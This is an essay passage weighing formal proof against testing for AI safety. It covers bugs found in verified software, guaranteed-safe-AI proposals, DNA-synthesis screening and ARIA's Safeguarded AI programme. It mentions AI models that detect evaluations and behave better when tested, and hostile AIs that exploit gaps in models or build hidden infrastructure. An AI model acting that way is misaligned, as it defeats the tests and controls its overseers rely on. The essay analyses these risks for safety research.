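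One participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* did defend the empirical claim, comparing a powerful AI to a genie that finds loopholes in wishes. A few tests would not expose loopholes that people are not clever enough to imagine. The questioner had in mind better tests, in which researchers who could inspect an AI's reasoning would give it a scenario and see whether it looks for a chance to deceive people. No test would be perfect, because deception has no clean definition, but people can recognise extreme cases. A proof seemed far harder to the questioner because it would have to cover every possible scenario. For example, someone watching Bob and Alice might be able to tell that Bob is manipulating her, but could hardly prove that he never will.

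The defender compared the problem to proving a sorting program correct, which nobody does by going through every possible list. The insight that lets a programmer design the method also explains why its output is always in order, so the proof takes little extra work. Similarly, the defender argued, once researchers understood what it means for an AI to be aligned, they could build one that passes the deception check by construction, and a team of experts could finish the proof in a year or two. This argument requires deception to have an exact definition, as sortedness does, and the questioner doubted that it has one.

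The questioner also pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests. The defender replied that engineers get most of their confidence from understanding a design and use tests to catch what they missed. They can make a beam twice as strong as needed, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer. The defender then said that proofs themselves play a fairly minor role, but that builders who don't have one probably don't understand the system well enough to predict whether it is safe. This view is more plausible than Muehlhauser's, but it requires understanding and treats proof only as a sign of it.

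Muehlhauser's essay blurs the difference between whether a proof adds confidence, all else being equal, and whether the same effort would achieve more if spent on testing. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, a year of work on proofs would raise that to 85%, and a year of testing would raise it to 90%. The proofs would help, but testing would be the better use of the year. The cryptographic cases support at most the claim that proofs help, since none of them compares the two uses of effort.

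*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* had already challenged MIRI on this point, arguing that a 40% chance of achieving measures that are 40% safe, which multiplies out to 16%, was better than a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. Yudkowsky rejected these numbers because he thought designs that seemed 40% safe to their inventors would almost certainly fail, and that only people who held themselves to a higher standard would think the problem through far enough to discover this. If he was right, the calculation is worthless, but he was relying on his own judgement of other people's proposals, and nobody had tested any of them.

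Another participant in the 2019 thread thought it was too early to say which approach was better. Turning "running this AI will be beneficial" into mathematics is an informal process, and the only way to gain confidence in the result is for many competent people to look for flaws and find none. Those people could look for flaws in the AI's design instead. They would have less to check in a formal statement, but the proof might take a great deal of work and might force the builders to choose a less capable design.

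### MIRI's position by 2026

AI developers have since taken the experimental route. Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes modern AI engineering as training enormous neural networks on enormous amounts of data, with little ambition to understand minds. The leading laboratories train their models towards the behaviour they want and then test them. Very large numbers of people use these models, though none has been proved safe. Their usefulness is evidence against the idea that an AI needs a proof to work, but it does not refute a claim about an AI that rewrites itself into a superintelligence.

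Testing now faces a version of Yudkowsky's context change. System cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models, describe signs that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Proof can't easily solve this problem, because nobody has a formal specification of honest behaviour.

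MIRI moved away from proof. In the 2019 thread, a member of its staff wrote that, as far as they knew, Soares and Yudkowsky did not see formal verification as very relevant. The staff member saw proofs mainly as a way to gain strong technical insight into a system. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a proof of good behaviour probably wouldn't be worth pursuing even if it were possible, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. They say the issue is "not about 'safety proofs'" and compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where the passengers have more urgent problems than faulty seatbelts.

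In 2013 MIRI hoped to build a Friendly AI and regarded proof as part of what would give it a chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky and Soares now want developers to stop, because they think nobody is close to knowing how to make a superintelligence friendly. They are at least as pessimistic about an AI built without that knowledge as Muehlhauser was about one built without a proof, but they no longer treat proof as the condition for success.

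## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

MIRI stopped treating proof as the condition for success, but other researchers still hope to prove AI systems safe. The best evidence of what they can expect comes from ordinary software, where programmers have proved several large programs correct and other researchers have then searched those programs for remaining bugs.

### Bugs in verified software

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into machine code. Its developers proved most of the translation correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler probably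 had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

CompCert's errors were outside its proofs. Six came from the unproved front end, which reads the C code. In one case, CompCert mistranslated a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1, so the test came out false. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers had proved their translation correct for a processor slightly different from the real one, much as Lindell did with Bluetooth. But Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, though it found them in that part of every other compiler tested. By early 2011 the main developer had extended the proofs to more of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the latest version found no wrong code. These results appeared two years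 before Muehlhauser's essay and would have supported both claims in its title.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines so that a service can survive a crash. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program, and the developers had proved that their code follows them. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors and found none. They did find 16 other bugs:

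| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code linking the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed and passed the program anyway |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

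One of the 11 bugs caused a crash inside a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. The function ran out of memory when a machine that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

The gap in IronFleet's specification did no harm because the programmers had written a check for duplicate requests, which the specification did not require. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The errors in the tools are more worrying for anyone who relies on machine-checked proofs, although none of them was in the core component that reasons about proofs.

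Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs reported over a year in four widely used, unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals, since these products have far more features and users. More recently, Antithesis, a software-testing company, found bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft's formal specification covers only the core protocol and omits details such as how to replace a machine or handle corrupted network packets.

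### The case for proof

Seven months before Muehlhauser's essay, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that proof was the best technique available for guaranteeing safety. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) proposed starting with AI in a tightly restricted environment. The designers would prove that the AI runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources and shuts down under specified conditions, and that any self-improvement preserves these limits. Such properties are much easier to specify than friendliness because they concern the machine rather than human values.

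He also warned that theorems are "only as good as the models they are based on". An AI with a reason to break its constraints would look for situations in which the model is wrong. He therefore wanted designers to prove that the constraints hold and also to give the AI goals compatible with them. He thought engineers could at best put a strict limit on a physical system's probability of failure, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

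Ten years later, Omohundro made a much stronger claim with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The best part of their case is that people need not trust, or even understand, the AI that writes a proof. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but one program that checks proofs is only 300 lines long. However clever an AI is, it can't make a correct checker accept an invalid proof. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write software, demand a proof that the software meets a specification, and run only what passes.

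Tegmark and Omohundro would build this requirement into hardware, so that graphics processors would not run a program, and drones would not fly, without a valid proof. They expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI tools would extract useful algorithms from trained networks and rewrite them in a verifiable form.

Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that only proof is good enough. The theorem says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. A computer has finitely many states, and they reason that if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, which a hostile AGI may find. This is reasonable for a complete mathematical description of a computer. But a proof rules out only the failures that the description includes,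 so it can't show that the physical machine is safe. The theorem also doesn't show that builders need to have the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without builders having a proof, but say that people would then be relying on evidence that an adversary could manipulate.

Their paper does not cite Muehlhauser's essay, and its strongest language conflicts with his view. They write that secure hardware could make breaking a rule "provably physically impossible", but Muehlhauser holds that a proof never gives that kind of certainty. Their list of unsolved problems is more cautious and includes finding out how far a real device can depart from its mathematical model.

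### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a conditional guarantee instead. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

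Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that can't be inspected to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests, at level 1, to proofs short enough for people to read, at level 10. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the developers know how much of the range of possible situations they have not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. An ordinary proof is the special case in which that limit is zero, but only relative to the world model.

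They also show how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If an AI provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this probability is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million, even though the proof is flawless in both cases. As one remedy, they suggest letting the AI act for a limited time and then verifying it again. Meanwhile, monitors would check for observations that contradict the model and switch control to a trustworthy backup system if they found any. The developers would still have to estimate ε, since a proof cannot provide it.

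In this scheme, Dalrymple and colleagues accept Muehlhauser's main argument, as Omohundro already had in his 2013 proposal. They present the scheme as part of a portfolio that includes testing, although they think testing alone is inadequate for powerful AI.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that the most worrying AIs are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an adequate world model must be possible. However, a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every plan the AI might choose, which is a much harder requirement than being accurate for the one plan an attacking AI does choose.

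### A worked example: DNA synthesis

Both papers discuss machines that make DNA to order. Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove that its machine will never make a dangerous pathogen. The simplest specification is that the machine must not make DNA containing any sequence on a forbidden list. Proving that the screening software correctly compares each order with the list is manageable. To extend the proof to the whole machine, the manufacturer must also model the hardware and show that nobody can bypass the software or alter the list, and that the chemistry produces the approved sequence.

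Such a machine would be useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the tasks that don't need a complex specification. But the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, such as newly designed ones, or what customers do with the DNA afterwards.

To cover those cases, the specification has to refer to harm. In one example, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a system that rejects any sequence somebody could use to produce a pathogen or toxin, and accepts sequences with beneficial uses. Without the second requirement, a machine that never makes anything would satisfy the specification.

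To connect molecular structure with disease, the world model must describe what the DNA does in a cell, how its products affect the human body, how people differ in resistance and what else a customer might combine with the DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers must learn from data. Their system would therefore certify only that the risk from a sequence stays below a chosen limit. If biologists have overlooked a way of causing disease, the true risk may exceed the limit even if the proof is correct.

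### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson criticised the plans for provably safe AI in 2024, pointing out that few developers use formal methods. In an online reply, Omohundro agreed that this was some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected AI to make proof more necessary, by strengthening attackers, and easier, by automating the mathematics. He also dismissed the common objection that no method can verify every possible program, arguing that engineers only need to verify programs they have designed to be verifiable.

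Dickson also objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Other participants debated the claim about physics. One argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure. Another replied that a computer of unlimited power could still derive the right freezing point of water from the known laws.

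Dickson and Omohundro could both be right, because the laws of physics can be complete and still be useless for calculating what a particular piece of DNA will do in a human body. Verifiers need models they can calculate with, and scientists usually build those from observations. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for biology, even if Omohundro is right about fundamental physics.

Omohundro conceded that moving from today's technology to provably safe replacements would be very hard and could involve "great hardship and loss of life". He saw this as a reason to start early.

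A participant who supported formal methods added that programmers can prove their own software resists attack, but that it is much harder to prove it will never damage other people's software. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server elsewhere on the internet, and nobody can write a specification that rules out a bug they don't know about. The participant expected biology to be far harder.

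When asked whether one could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, against attacks by AI. This is more achievable, but an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called that issue "potentially huge" and said that his designs for a safe final state require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

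### ARIA's British programme

David Dalrymple pursued these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs, and ARIA backed the resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. ARIA described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's founders hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

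In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

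It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That weakened the case for a gatekeeper, because people can avoid one if they can get powerful AI elsewhere. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a further reason in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

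In August 2026 Mathematics for Safe AI became part of a broader ARIA research area, *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. In a note accompanying Dalrymple's original document, ARIA attributed the move only to "an evolution of our research portfolio". It added that the original beliefs still held, the remit continued in full and the change had not affected any active funding. Safeguarded AI is due to run until the end of 2027.

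The earlier changes matter more for Muehlhauser's argument because they moved the programme's emphasis from controlling what a powerful AI does to proving that the software it writes is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers can specify what a firewall must block far more easily than they can specify harm.

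### What AI theorem proving changes

Omohundro's forecast about mathematics has held up well. In 2023 he and Tegmark cited an AI system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a large library, and in 2024 he repeated a prediction that AI would prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions.

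Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that verifying a whole operating system had taken people "gargantuan effort". ARIA now wants large groups of AI agents to write software and its proofs together. A proof checker would reject a faulty argument like the one behind the 2007 signature scheme. As Yudkowsky recognized, it is also almost as reliable on long proofs as on short ones.

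But a checker can't establish that a theorem is the one people need. Mathematicians can compare the Lean statement of VP ≠ VNP with the original because they have long agreed on what it means, but there is no agreed definition of safety for a powerful AI.

Making proofs easier to produce may even make a poor specification more dangerous. Human programmers often fill gaps in a specification with common sense, but an AI that searches for any program with a valid proof may find one that meets the specification in a way nobody wanted, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measures of harm can fail similarly, working well until a capable system starts optimising for them.

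Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proof, trust will depend mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Ammann also wants outsiders, such as regulators, to have good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which is where the Bluetooth proof fell short. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects includes a separate track for adversarial evaluation.

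Fonseca and colleagues had already tried two ways of checking a specification, and AI could make both much less work. One is to damage a program deliberately and see whether it still passes verification. Their tool disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code until it reproduced the gap that allowed duplicate requests. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another.

The other is to prove what a specification permits. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combination permitted a single operation to leave the counter at any value. This is obviously wrong, but with the DNA synthesiser, it might take a biologist to recognise an unacceptable consequence, and with a general-purpose AI, people might disagree about whether a consequence was unacceptable.
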